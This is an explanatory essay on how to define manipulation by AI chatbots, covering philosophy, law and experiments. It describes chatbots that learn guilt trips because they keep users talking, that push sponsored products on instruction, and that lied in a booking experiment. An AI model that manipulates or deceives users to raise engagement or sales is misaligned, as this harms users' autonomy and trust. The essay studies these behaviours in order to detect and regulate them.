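Marcia Baron and Kate Manne both argued in 2014 that such requirements are too strong. In a chapter on *mens rea*, the legal term for the guilty mind that most crimes require, Baron thinks "a combination of intent and recklessness" can be enough for manipulation. Someone with this combination aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about how they do it.

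On Baron's account, people can manipulate someone without planning to distort that person's judgement, and they need not be aware of their intention. For example, a man who wants his sister to lend him money might flatter her, sulk, and mention what he did for her when their mother was ill, until something works. This can be manipulation even if he thinks he is simply asking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Manne's chapter, *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive*. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who, she thinks, show her too little attention. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

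Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative. It is harder to deny this of all young children, who sometimes seem manipulative before they can form complicated intentions, or of adults who manipulate out of habit.

However, both philosophers' examples still involve some intention. Baron's manipulator wants a particular result. Joan has a motive that she doesn't recognise, and this motive makes her gifts seem manipulative. If she had bought the same gifts because she misread the price tags, her relatives might feel just as guilty, but few people would call her manipulative. According to the Cardiff University essay, most philosophers who work on manipulation already accept that the intention can be unconscious.

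### What the 2021 paper takes from Baron

Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation does not require intent. They cite Baron's view that a human manipulator need not be aware of an intent to manipulate, and then say that a language agent need not have such an intent at all. Their claim goes further than Baron's, because a person can have an intention without being aware of it.

Baron supports leaving "intent to manipulate" out of a definition of manipulation if the phrase means an intention to distort someone's thinking, because her reckless manipulator can lack that intention. If it means any intention to influence the person, she doesn't support leaving it out, because her manipulator always aims to get someone to do something. The 2021 definition requires neither kind of intention.

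Still, the definition partly follows Baron's structure. The agent's objective corresponds to the manipulator's aim, and training that rewards a user's response regardless of what caused it corresponds to recklessness. The comparison works well for a chatbot that has learned to use guilt trips because they keep users talking, but badly for one that produces a guilt trip by chance, since the reward comes only after the guilt trip.

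Recklessness is also difficult to apply to a machine. In criminal law it usually means that someone knew of a risk and ignored it, but a training algorithm doesn't know of any risks. Negligence requires only that someone failed to take the care they should have, which may be why some accounts of machine manipulation use negligence instead.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

On one view, machines cannot manipulate, because manipulation requires intentions and they have none. This view keeps the ordinary meaning of the word and directs blame at people. When someone complains that an app is manipulating its users, they may mean that the company is doing so.

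The Cardiff University essay describes a case where that translation fails. An imaginary engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to recommend videos and adverts that will interest users, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm learns to show Americans far-right videos urging insurrection, together with adverts for guns. Some viewers sympathise, while others are repelled but keep watching. The engineer did not expect any of this. If manipulation requires intent, nobody has manipulated these viewers, although a human editor who chose the same videos to get the same reaction would have.

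The assumption that machines have no intentions is more plausible for an algorithm that ranks videos than for a chatbot that writes out a plan before it answers.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, suggests treating the two sides of the interaction separately. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Technology can enable injustice, so a person can be manipulated by technology. This account avoids questions about the machine's mind, but an evaluator would need a theory of justice to decide whether Dana's half hour of further messages counts.

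A milder position is that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, while machines manipulate in a looser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this idea to *Manipulative Machines*, by Jessica Pepp and colleagues, and notes that Sven Nyholm writes of "manipulation-like" influences. Such language lets people name the danger without claiming that software has intentions, much as biologists call a bird's false alarm "deceptive".

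But someone still has to decide which influences are enough like manipulation. A natural test is whether a human who did the same thing deliberately would be manipulating. The answer depends on which intentions the evaluator imagines that human having. For example, a swindler and a kind but tactless friend might praise the same weak business plan in the same words.

### An explanation in place of an intention

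In the Cardiff University essay, Pepp and colleagues make a stronger claim than the encyclopedia's summary suggests. They write that talk of algorithms manipulating people "isn't metaphorical or imprecise talk at all". On their view, a behaviour is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

- it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making;
- this tendency partly explains why the behaviour exists.

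The imaginary Instagram algorithm meets both conditions, because it shows the videos partly because of viewers' visceral reactions, which keep them watching longer than they would rationally choose. The stranger in the restaurant does not meet the second condition, even if she owns the restaurant, since the effect of her face on Daniel is not why it looks the way it does. Joan's gifts meet it if she gives them because they make people feel guilty, even if she doesn't realize that this is why.

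The second condition generalizes the stricter benefit clause, under which a guilt trip counts as manipulation only if past reward explains why the agent sends it. The condition doesn't specify how direct the explanation has to be. A model that only predicts text produces guilt trips because web text contains them, but people wrote many of them because they work. If this indirect explanation is enough, even pure imitation can count as manipulation.

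The account may also remain too broad. A newborn's cry probably evolved in part because it makes parents respond before they have thought about it, yet few people would say the baby is manipulating them. A defender could reply that parents have good reasons to respond. But then a good outcome would excuse influence that bypasses reason, and the smoking warnings would raise the same problem again.

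### Indifference to reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that philosophers have focused too much on what manipulators intend and should look at what they fail to intend. Manipulators choose whatever works without caring whether it reveals any reasons, whereas persuaders want people to change their minds because they see a reason to. Klenk compares this indifference to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

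On this account, an influencer avoids manipulation only if the method reveals reasons to the other person and the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not. A method reveals reasons if it helps people recognise their reasons and so makes them more likely to do what those reasons support. It can work through feelings as well as arguments.

Klenk's account explains why pressure and good arguments can both be manipulative. In one of his cases, Mark tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the food he cooked. The threat doesn't help her see why the meal is worth eating. In another, a politician who cares nothing for the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. Her arguments reveal reasons to voters, but she would have used something else if it had worked better. Klenk also allows that people can manipulate unintentionally when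 they sulk or charm because they are so preoccupied with getting what they want.

This approach suits machines because it doesn't require proof of a hidden intention. Klenk suggests that researchers could use causal models to test whether a machine's choice of method depends on whether the method reveals reasons. A rough version of this test, drawn from Gorin's later proposal, is to check whether training would reward a bad argument as much as an equally effective good one.

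However, an assistant that learns only from users' approval would fail this test even when it explains a tax form correctly. Klenk says that an influence either is manipulation or isn't, so the tax explanation would count as manipulation. He could call it harmless, since he thinks manipulation is wrong only in some contexts. But a definition that includes nearly all of the assistant's replies would give little help to a developer deciding which ones to remove.

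Accusing a machine of indifference is also odd, because a lamp is as indifferent to revealing reasons as a slot machine is. Klenk uses "negligence" as a technical term for a way of choosing methods, so his account applies only where something makes a choice. For a chatbot, the choice might be the model's choice of words or the training algorithm's selection of the model's habits, and an evaluator has to decide which.

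### The designer's lack of care

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another possibility, that an algorithm could be manipulative when, and because, its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. Designers have minds and can take precautions. This view also covers the engineer at Instagram, who didn't intend to manipulate anyone but might have been expected to check what the algorithm was showing people.

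Its weakness is that it can classify identical chatbots differently. Suppose two companies release companion chatbots that send Dana the same guilt trip. One company ran no tests, while the other tested thoroughly and missed the problem through bad luck. On this view only the first chatbot is manipulative, although Dana loses the same half hour either way. She would also have to investigate the company to find out whether its chatbot had manipulated her.

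How careful the designer was is more useful for deciding who is responsible than for deciding whether a system manipulates. The Cardiff University essay calls the algorithm the manipulator but says companies must take precautions before releasing it. Carroll and colleagues also insist that talking about a system's intent does not absolve its designers.

### Reading intent from behaviour

Carroll and colleagues look for a way to use intent without claiming that machines have minds. They describe possible definitions of manipulation by four features, which they call axes:

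- **Incentives:** whether influencing people would raise the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** whether an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** how far the influence leaves people worse off.

They don't combine these into a final definition, and each axis has problems. They think manipulation probably has to be covert, since people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. The chatbot's attempt to guilt-trip Dana fits neither description. She may see what it is doing and resent it, so she isn't being persuaded, but she isn't being coerced either, because she has an acceptable alternative, going to bed. Harm is difficult to measure because people's moods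 and opinions change anyway, so an evaluator has to estimate how they would have changed without the system.

Carroll and colleagues include intent in their definition of manipulation because a system may have an incentive that it never acts on, for example because it had too little data or training. They also consider the strictest definition without intent, which would require influence to be covert, harmful and rewarded. They find even this too lax, because it would count as manipulation a message that the system tried once while exploring different behaviours.

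The difficulty is to say what counts as planning. Carroll and colleagues summarise a proposal by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, on which a system roughly intends an action if:

- it performed the action;
- it could have done something else;
- the action was at least as good for the system as any alternative.

The third condition means that EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*b*) for every available alternative *b*, where *a* is the action and EU is expected utility. Checking this requires the system's utility function, which gives the value it places on each outcome, and its world model, which predicts what each action will lead to.

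Suppose a chatbot assigns one point to each further message in a conversation. It predicts 12 more messages after a guilt trip, 9 after a promise to reveal a secret and 2 after a friendly goodbye. If it sends the guilt trip, it does so intentionally. But if it had predicted 15 messages after the promise, the guilt trip would have been a mistake by its own scoring, and so not intended. The user could react identically in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell them apart by watching the user.

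Developers know the reward used to train a language model, but the model may optimize for something else. It also has no separate list of predictions about its users that developers could read. Carroll and colleagues hope that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will help.

Even with that information, the conditions only separate deliberate actions from mistakes. A system that always chose its best option would intend both its helpful explanations and its guilt trips. An evaluator would still need the other axes, or something like clause 2b, to tell which intended messages were manipulative.

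Hal Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, based another proposal on criminal law. In his most basic definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Because the definition applies to particular results, an evaluator can ask separately whether a chatbot intended Dana to feel guilty and whether it intended her to stay. But a chatbot that persuades someone to vote a certain way cannot observe the vote, so by Ashton's definition it cannot intend it. It could still intend that person to write that she has changed her mind.

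A more practical test, which doesn't require seeing inside the model, uses a definition of agents from later work by Kenton and colleagues. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. An evaluator could take a chatbot that guilt-trips users and have it talk to simulated users who leave when they feel guilty but stay when they are praised. If the chatbot switches to praise, that is evidence that it was using guilt trips to keep people talking.

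The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment also changed tactics when a filter removed its lies from the training data, but through further training. A released chatbot that no longer learns might keep using a tactic that had stopped working, so an outside evaluator could only look for changes in tactics within a conversation.

This behavioural notion of intent is closer to the 2021 paper than the two papers' definitions suggest. In the 2021 paper, Kenton and colleagues say that anyone who draws a causal influence diagram takes the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as if it had goals because that predicts its behaviour well. Neither paper requires the goals to exist in any deeper sense.

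The table applies the main accounts to a chatbot's guilt trip that keeps Dana awake. The answers depend on how the chatbot came to produce it. In the last column, the chatbot has learned only to predict text.

| Account | Produced once by chance in training | Learned because it kept users talking | Copied from web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 definition | Manipulation | Manipulation | Error |
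| Intent required, and machines have none | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| The effect must explain the behaviour | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Unclear |
| Indifference to reasons | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Designer's lack of care | Only if the company was careless | Only if the company was careless | Only if the company was careless |
| Intent as planning | Not manipulation | If it changes tactics when guilt stops working | If it changes tactics when guilt stops working |

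The accounts come closest to agreeing about guilt trips that a chatbot has learned because they work, so developers can look for these first without settling the philosophical dispute.

### Intent in the law

Lawmakers have faced the same choice for decades in financial markets, where manipulation generally means giving a false impression of supply, demand or price. According to Carroll and colleagues, the United States requires manipulation to be intentional, but the United Kingdom does not. Suppose a trading program learns by itself to place large orders and cancel them, so that other traders overestimate demand. The British rules could apply without proof that anyone planned this, while an American prosecutor would have to prove intent. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices don't require intent, but courts still treat intent as key evidence because it is so hard to prove.

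The European Union's AI Act refers to both purpose and effect. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

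Because an effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that a company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. Recital 29, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the company need not have intended the harm either. But the word "purposefully" seems to require intent after all. A company might argue that a tactic its chatbot learned in training had no purpose. A plausible reply is that the word describes the technique rather than the company, and that a tactic has a purpose in the relevant sense if training reinforced it because it kept users talking.

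The EU AI Act's ban on subliminal techniques doesn't require them to be purposeful. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* summarises the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, which describe subliminal techniques as covert by nature and able to influence decisions by getting around a person's rational defences. But the ban also applies when people know about the technique and cannot resist it, so it doesn't depend entirely on concealment. Both the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them must comply.

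The harm requirement makes the ban much narrower than the 2021 definition. Recital 29 gives sufficiently important damage to physical health, psychological health or financial interests as examples of significant harm. Dana's lost half hour almost certainly doesn't qualify. If the chatbot kept her awake every night until she became ill, the ban might apply. But Article 5(1)(a) has no benefit condition, so a system that merely imitated manipulative text could be banned if it met the other requirements.

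This ban remained in force in late 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems but, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing that already applied. It also added two prohibited practices to the existing eight. In *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, Radel-Cormann (2026) writes that the new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026. They include a ban on certain systems that generate or manipulate realistic images and video, where "manipulate" refers to altering a picture, not influencing a person.

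### "Deliberately" in Google DeepMind's 2026 definition

Researchers at Google DeepMind have also returned to the language of intent. El-Sayed and colleagues left intention out of their 2024 definition of manipulative outputs, but the definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes the word "deliberately".

If a definition of manipulation requires the model to have intent, an evaluator must establish what the model intends before calling anything manipulation. The 2026 experiments do not depend on this, since the researchers can count manipulative cues in a model's text without inferring intent. If the definition instead requires intent from the person who instructs the model, it covers a scammer who orders a chatbot to frighten people but excludes the accidents that Kenton and colleagues worried about in 2021.

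"Deliberately" is most usefully read as separating systematic tactics from stray errors. The benefit condition did this in 2021, and the 2024 definition had no replacement for it. On this reading, a model uses guilt trips deliberately if it uses them because they work. Evaluators can test that by changing how simulated users respond.

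## Harmless influence and nudges

The benefit condition excludes stray errors but not influence that people enjoy. Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition also covers "presumably harmless entertainment", such as a story that plays on the reader's emotions, a joke that works by briefly causing a false belief, or anything with an unexpected plot twist. They call this breadth a "notable downside".

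Suppose a company rewards a storytelling chatbot for high ratings, and a user named Omar asks it for a detective story. The story leads him to suspect the gardener for twenty pages, then reveals that the narrator is the murderer. Omar is so pleased that he gives it five stars. Clause 1 holds because he has read the story, and clause 2a holds because his rating raises the reward. The twist pleased him because he had believed something false, which is cause (ii) in clause 2b.

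One could object that the story with the twist gave Omar a false belief only about its plot, not about the world. This objection works less well for jokes, because a chatbot that writes "I've just deleted your essay" and adds "only joking" briefly causes a false belief about the world. Sad stories are harder to judge, because if Omar cries over a dog that never existed, it is unclear whether his grief fits the situation.

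### Labelled entertainment

Kenton and colleagues suggest that some of these cases might not count as manipulation if the agent "makes clear that it's providing entertainment". Their definition has no exception for labels, so a label can help only by changing whether one of the clauses holds. It plausibly does so in Omar's case, because he asked for a detective story and expects it to mislead him. He therefore treats his suspicion of the gardener as a guess, and a guess isn't faulty just because it turns out to be wrong.

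However, exempting a whole product because it is labeled as entertainment would exempt too much. If Dana's companion app carried a notice saying that its characters are fictional and exist for entertainment, her guilt at bedtime would be just as unwarranted, and she would still lose half an hour of sleep. A narrower exemption could cover effects that stay within the entertainment, such as tears over the dog, but not effects on decisions about sleep, money or other people. Cliffhangers would still be hard to classify, because they are an ordinary part of storytelling but also keep people up.

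People can also see a label without letting it change how they judge what they read. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book, most with a chatbot's help. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". When they told the chatbot to promote these, 61.2% of participants chose one. When they also warned participants and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% did, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't take them into account when they weighed the chatbot's advice. The philosophers De Marco and Douglas question the more general assumption that transparency makes a nudge easier to resist.

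Entertainment labels may work differently from advertising labels, because they invite people to play along rather than disclose a commercial interest. But the entertainment exemption depends on what the user understood, and the experiment is a reason not to assume users understood just because there was a notice.

### What it costs to flag everything

Kenton and colleagues also defend the breadth of their definition. From a "safety/security mindset", they "would rather be aware of each of these behaviours", even those that may benefit the human. They say this about cases like the smoking warnings, but the reasoning applies equally to entertainment. A security team logs every failed login, although most are typing errors, because an attack would look the same at first. Likewise, a chatbot that can reliably make readers cry could use the same skill to sell them something.

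Whether this is a good policy depends on how many harmless replies it flags and what happens to them. Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 replies. Of these, 100 are harmful manipulation, and another 5,000 meet the 2021 definition but are harmless, such as stories, jokes and vivid health advice. A detector that applied the definition perfectly would flag 50 harmless replies for every harmful one.

A more realistic detector might catch 90% of the replies that meet the definition and wrongly flag 1% of those that don't. The last row of the table adds an exemption for labelled entertainment, on the assumption that it covers 4,000 of the harmless replies but also 20 harmful ones in labelled role-play.

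| Detector | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Harmless per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Realistic | 90 | 5,449 | 61 |
| Realistic, with labelled entertainment exempt | 72 | 1,849 | 26 |

Most of the false alarms come from the definition, so a better detector would barely reduce them. Exempting labelled entertainment reduces them much more, but the realistic detector then misses 18 harmful replies it would otherwise have caught.

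If the developer only stores the flagged replies and examines a sample, 61 harmless replies for every manipulative one is tolerable. If somebody has to spend two minutes on each, reviewing the realistic detector's flags would take about 185 hours, and people who find nothing wrong 98% of the time will probably stop reading carefully. Using the flags as penalties in training would be worse, because nearly all the penalties would fall on harmless replies and the chatbot would mainly learn to stop telling stories. The security argument therefore supports a broad definition for monitoring, but not for deciding which behavior to train out of the chatbot.

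### Defaults and framing

The 2021 paper doesn't discuss nudges, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's term for subtle influences meant to help people choose better. A nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any or changing their price. Many nudges are well meant, and philosophers disagree about which are manipulative.

The best-known kind of nudge is the *default*, which is what happens if a person does nothing. Under an opt-in system for organ donation, people become donors only if they register. Under an opt-out system, they count as donors unless they object, and many more people end up on the register. Carroll and colleagues mix up the two systems when they describe this effect, but they sensibly attribute it to inertia and the mental effort of changing a default. Ivanković and Moles (2025) note in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and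 the evidence-based view* that the benefit goes to patients who need organs rather than to the person nudged.

Defaults can bypass deliberation even in the strictest sense, unlike any of the seven tactics in the 2021 paper. Suppose an assistant ends a long message with "I'll renew your subscription on Friday unless you tell me not to". A user who skims the message may never consider whether she wants to renew.

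Framing works differently, because the person does think about the decision. A surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and the wording affects the patient's decision without giving the patient another reason to accept or refuse.

However, a nudged person may still be reasoning well. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that many of the mental shortcuts that nudges rely on are good rules, which people can drop when they see a better way to reason. Someone who accepts the default pension plan, for example, may reasonably assume that an expert chose it. If so, the nudge hasn't bypassed her deliberation and doesn't meet clause 2b. Parmer also warns that designers can rely on people's good reasoning to lead them to the designers' own ends. The benefit condition in the 2021 definition addresses something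 similar, but it matters only if one of the three causes is also present.

### The crowded subway car

Some defenders of nudges argue that framing can't be manipulative if it is unavoidable. The surgeon has to give one figure or the other, or give both and put one first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Since some influence will occur anyway, these defenders see nothing wrong with choosing it deliberately.

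Noggle replies with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse bumping the rival off the train on purpose.

The example refutes the simple version of the argument, but it relies on intention, which an intent-free definition can't use. The benefit condition doesn't fully replace intention, because a clumsy passenger who knocked out a rival by accident would benefit just as much. The stricter clause, which requires past benefit to explain the behaviour, comes closer. It would distinguish a chatbot that frames operations in terms of survival because this raised its reward from one that does so out of habit.

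The comparison with framing is also imperfect, because passengers in a crowded car can avoid pushing each other out of the door, but any wording the surgeon chooses will affect the patient. Ivanković and Moles use this point to make a better version of the argument. In their example, Carolyn manages a school cafeteria and can predict fairly well what pupils will choose under any layout, including the one she inherited. Even if she leaves the food where it is, she still decides what many of them will eat. So pupils can't reasonably complain that she arranged the food with their choices in mind, though they can complain about which foods she promotes.

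They contrast Carolyn with "Naïve Bill", who understands the effects of only one layout. He could have avoided steering anyone, so a customer can fairly object if he tries that layout. A company that tests different versions of a chatbot's answers on thousands of users is in Carolyn's position. It can't defend an old layout that sells more insurance by pointing out that nobody designed it to do so.

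Ivanković and Moles also argue that foreseeing an effect with reasonable certainty can be morally close to intending it. This would suit an intent-free approach, since companies' test results are easier to examine than anyone's intentions. But critics can still object to a nudge even if some influence is inevitable. In *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, Hansen and Jespersen (2013) hold that policymakers who intervene intentionally take on responsibilities they would not otherwise have, although they don't think nudging is always manipulation.

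### A chatbot that lists five hotels

A chatbot that recommends several hotels has to list one of them first. Suppose a user asks for five hotels in Lisbon and books the first one without comparing them. If we assume that this counts as bypassing her deliberation, only the benefit condition is in doubt.

If the company rewarded the chatbot only for accurate descriptions, her booking earns it no reward, so clause 2a doesn't hold and any steering is an error. The same list in the same order is manipulation if the company rewarded the chatbot for bookings that earn a commission, or if it rewarded user satisfaction and she gives a good rating because the top hotel suited her.

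The distinction between accuracy and commission makes sense for a developer, who can remove the incentive in one case and has none to remove in the other. The user might reasonably care about it too. Sunstein (2015) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that objections to manipulation become stronger as the influencer's motives become more self-interested. But it seems wrong to treat satisfaction like commission, since a chatbot that puts the most suitable hotel first is doing what the user asked. The benefit condition can't separate satisfaction from commission, and the same problem arose with the assistant rewarded for approval.

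The effect of order alone is often small. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), the order of products shifted people's choices by about 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues had one version of their chatbot show sponsored books first but describe all books neutrally. Participants chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

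The much larger effect of active promotion came from what the chatbot wrote. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and it was far more likely to attach caveats to the other books. Criticism of the alternatives predicted participants' choices better than praise for the sponsored books did. An evaluator of the hotel chatbot should therefore compare the descriptions before examining the order.

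The order of options can also affect what models recommend. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested whether a hotel's position in a model's input list affects its chance of being recommended. On average, hotels in later positions lost only 2 to 4 percentage points compared with the first, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash the advantage of being first was about 26 points. This quirk may serve no objective, which would make it an error under the 2021 definition. But a booking site that knew about it could sell the first position in the model's input, and the quirk would then make money for the site even though the model's reward had not changed.

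The benefit condition can therefore miss cases where companies steer a model by instruction. In the book experiment, an instruction was enough to get the models to sell books, without training them to do so. Measured by the training objective, a participant's choice of a sponsored book may have brought the model no benefit, so one of the clearest cases of commercial steering would count as an error. Kenton and colleagues can answer that they were concerned with accidents, and that a sales pitch ordered by a company isn't an accident. An evaluator who wants to include such cases could treat the company's instruction as the agent's objective.

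Some chatbots already show advertisements. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. Advertisements aren't evidence that anyone rewards the model for sales, but they give outsiders a reason to ask whether anyone does.

### What "neutral" can mean

If every list steers somebody, a neutral list can't mean one without influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, and that many would be useless if they didn't. For instance, a system that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what pupils believe. Comparing users with how they would have been without the system doesn't give a neutral standard either, because somebody has to decide what "without" means. For a recommender system, it could mean random posts,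 the newest posts first, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

Random order is another candidate. Ivanković and Moles doubt it partly because of cases like surgery and landscape architecture, but randomising is much easier for a chatbot than for a surgeon or a landscape architect. If first place is worth 4 points, shuffling five hotels gives each one that advantage a fifth of the time. This is fair to the hotels, but each user still sees a list that favours one hotel, and she can no longer learn anything useful from the order. Ivanković and Moles add that chance will sometimes produce a harmful arrangement. If designers remove the harmful ones, they are again choosing among arrangements.

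Users can also set the standard themselves, for example by asking for hotels in order of price, but this protects only those who know to ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested a similar remedy on twelve models that had a reason to favour sponsored products. A request of roughly two dozen words removed this bias in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful.

An intent-free definition can most usefully call a presentation "neutral" when the agent's gain has no effect on it. An evaluator can test this by moving the commission from one hotel to another and checking whether the list or the descriptions change. Salvi and colleagues used a similar design, choosing the sponsored books at random, so the books' quality can't explain why the chatbot described them so differently. A satisfaction-trained chatbot that puts the most suitable hotel first would pass the commission test,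 even though it meets the benefit condition. The test can't show that the list is good for the user, or that she would approve of it.

### A neutral word or an accusation

Whether the 2021 definition is too broad depends partly on whether the word "manipulation" is meant as a criticism. In ordinary conversation it usually is, but the word can also be neutral, as when a pilot manipulates the controls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues also use it neutrally about people, more or less as a synonym for "influence".

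Philosophers mostly avoid making wrongness part of the definition of manipulation. Allen Wood argues that moral arguments work better when words like "manipulation" refer to objective facts that people can cite as reasons for condemning something. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts much everyday tact as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly.

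Marcia Baron takes a middle position. She presumes that manipulation is wrong, but thinks circumstances can cancel or outweigh that presumption. In drama and games they cancel it, so a playwright who manipulates the audience's feelings needs no excuse. When an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, one could say instead that saving lives outweighs the wrong without removing it. On this view, Omar's detective story can be manipulative without being at all objectionable, so the definition doesn't need to exempt it.

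Kenton and colleagues wanted to detect manipulation without judging whether it is wrong, so they needed a morally neutral concept. For that purpose, counting plot twists as manipulation is acceptable, though it creates extra work, like the hours of checking in the invented example. Their suggestion that labelled entertainment might not be manipulative makes sense mainly if "manipulation" implies wrongdoing, which would make the word unfair to storytellers.

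Their concept still isn't free of value judgements, because an evaluator has to decide which mental states are "faulty". Carroll and colleagues even interpret the three causes in clause 2b as kinds of harm, although the 2021 paper allows for the human ending up better off. The neutral sense is also hard to maintain in public. If a company announced that 5% of its chatbot's replies were manipulative, few readers would guess that most of those replies were harmless, such as jokes and bedtime stories.

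## Influence the user would endorse

Suppose Samir keeps skipping his morning run and asks a fitness chatbot to shame him out of bed. The next morning it writes, "Seven o'clock and you're still lying there. You promised yourself this time would be different." Samir feels ashamed and goes for a run. The company that built the chatbot rewarded it in training for every workout its users completed.

Under the 2021 definition, this may well be manipulation. Samir read the message, and his run is the kind of response that the training rewarded. If his shame was out of proportion to a missed run, he adopted a faulty mental state. If shame got him out of bed rather than his reasons for running, the message bypassed his deliberation in Raz's broad sense. The definition includes no condition about consent or approval, so his request matters only if it changes how the message got him to run. It might,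 because someone who has asked for an insult can treat it as just a reminder to get up, much as Omar treated his suspicion of the gardener as a guess. But people can also ask for shame and then feel far more of it than they expected.

Most people would say that the chatbot did what Samir wanted, which suggests that his approval should matter. He could give it before or after the influence. One could also ask what he would approve of if he knew more and had time to think.

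### Approval before and after

Consent given beforehand is the easiest kind to check, because Samir's request is in the transcript. But it covers only what he foresaw. He agreed to remarks about lying in bed, but probably not to remarks about his weight. He may also change his mind. If he writes "not today, my knee hurts" in the morning, that message conflicts with last night's request, which he made because he knows he invents excuses.

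One commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* wrote that people can consent to manipulation, which then becomes guidance, therapy or life coaching. Another replied that plenty of people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. On this view, people who consent are predicting, from what they know about the coach, that they will later be glad of the changes. A user who downloaded a chatbot yesterday may know too little about it to make that prediction well.

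Samir's approval afterwards is better informed, because he now knows what the shaming felt like. However, the influence may itself have produced the approval. Byrnes points out that people who have been successfully brainwashed will, by definition, be very happy about it in hindsight. If a developer exempted all influence that users later approved of, a chatbot's influence could qualify by changing users so that they approved of it.

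### Tarsney's definition

The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses hypothetical approval instead. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, which the journal *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025, defines a statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further away from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A person is in such conditions if:

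- someone has presented her with all the available information that is relevant to the choice;
- she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that the user draws the right conclusions from this information, reasons well, or has unlimited time. Nobody can find out what the all-knowing, infallible advisers that philosophers often imagine would say, but an evaluator could at least approximate semi-ideal conditions by giving volunteers a large file of information and a free week to study it.

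Tarsney's standard for endorsement is what the better-informed person would consider appropriate for someone in her actual circumstances, which isn't always what she would do if she knew more. A fully informed Samir would know that his knee is fine, so he wouldn't bother with a scan. But he could still endorse a scan for the real Samir, who doesn't know this.

To apply the definition, an evaluator first determines what the person would have chosen if the speaker had not intervened. The speaker's statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something she would consider worse from the semi-ideal standpoint.

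Tarsney defines deception in the same way, with beliefs in place of choices. Suppose Samir thinks there is a 30% chance that a diet will help him, and would put it at 60% under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers his estimate to 20% is deceptive, but one that raises it to 50% is not. A statement that raises it to 95% is also deceptive, because it leaves him 35 points away from 60%, and he started 30 points away.

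A true statement can be manipulative without being deceptive about its subject. Suppose Samir expects his enjoyment of a running club to be 8 out of 10 and of a swimming class to be 6. With full information, he would expect 5 and 3. A chatbot truthfully describes the running club's problems and says nothing about the swimming class. Samir lowers his rating of the running club to 5 and joins the swimming class, which he still rates at 6. His opinion of the running club is now more accurate, but he has made the worse choice.

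### Why effects, and whose standard

Tarsney leaves out mental states partly because, like Kenton and colleagues, he thinks they are too hard to attribute to AI systems. Sometimes no human has the relevant intention either. A political campaign might use a language model to write individual text messages to voters, and some of the messages might be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing.

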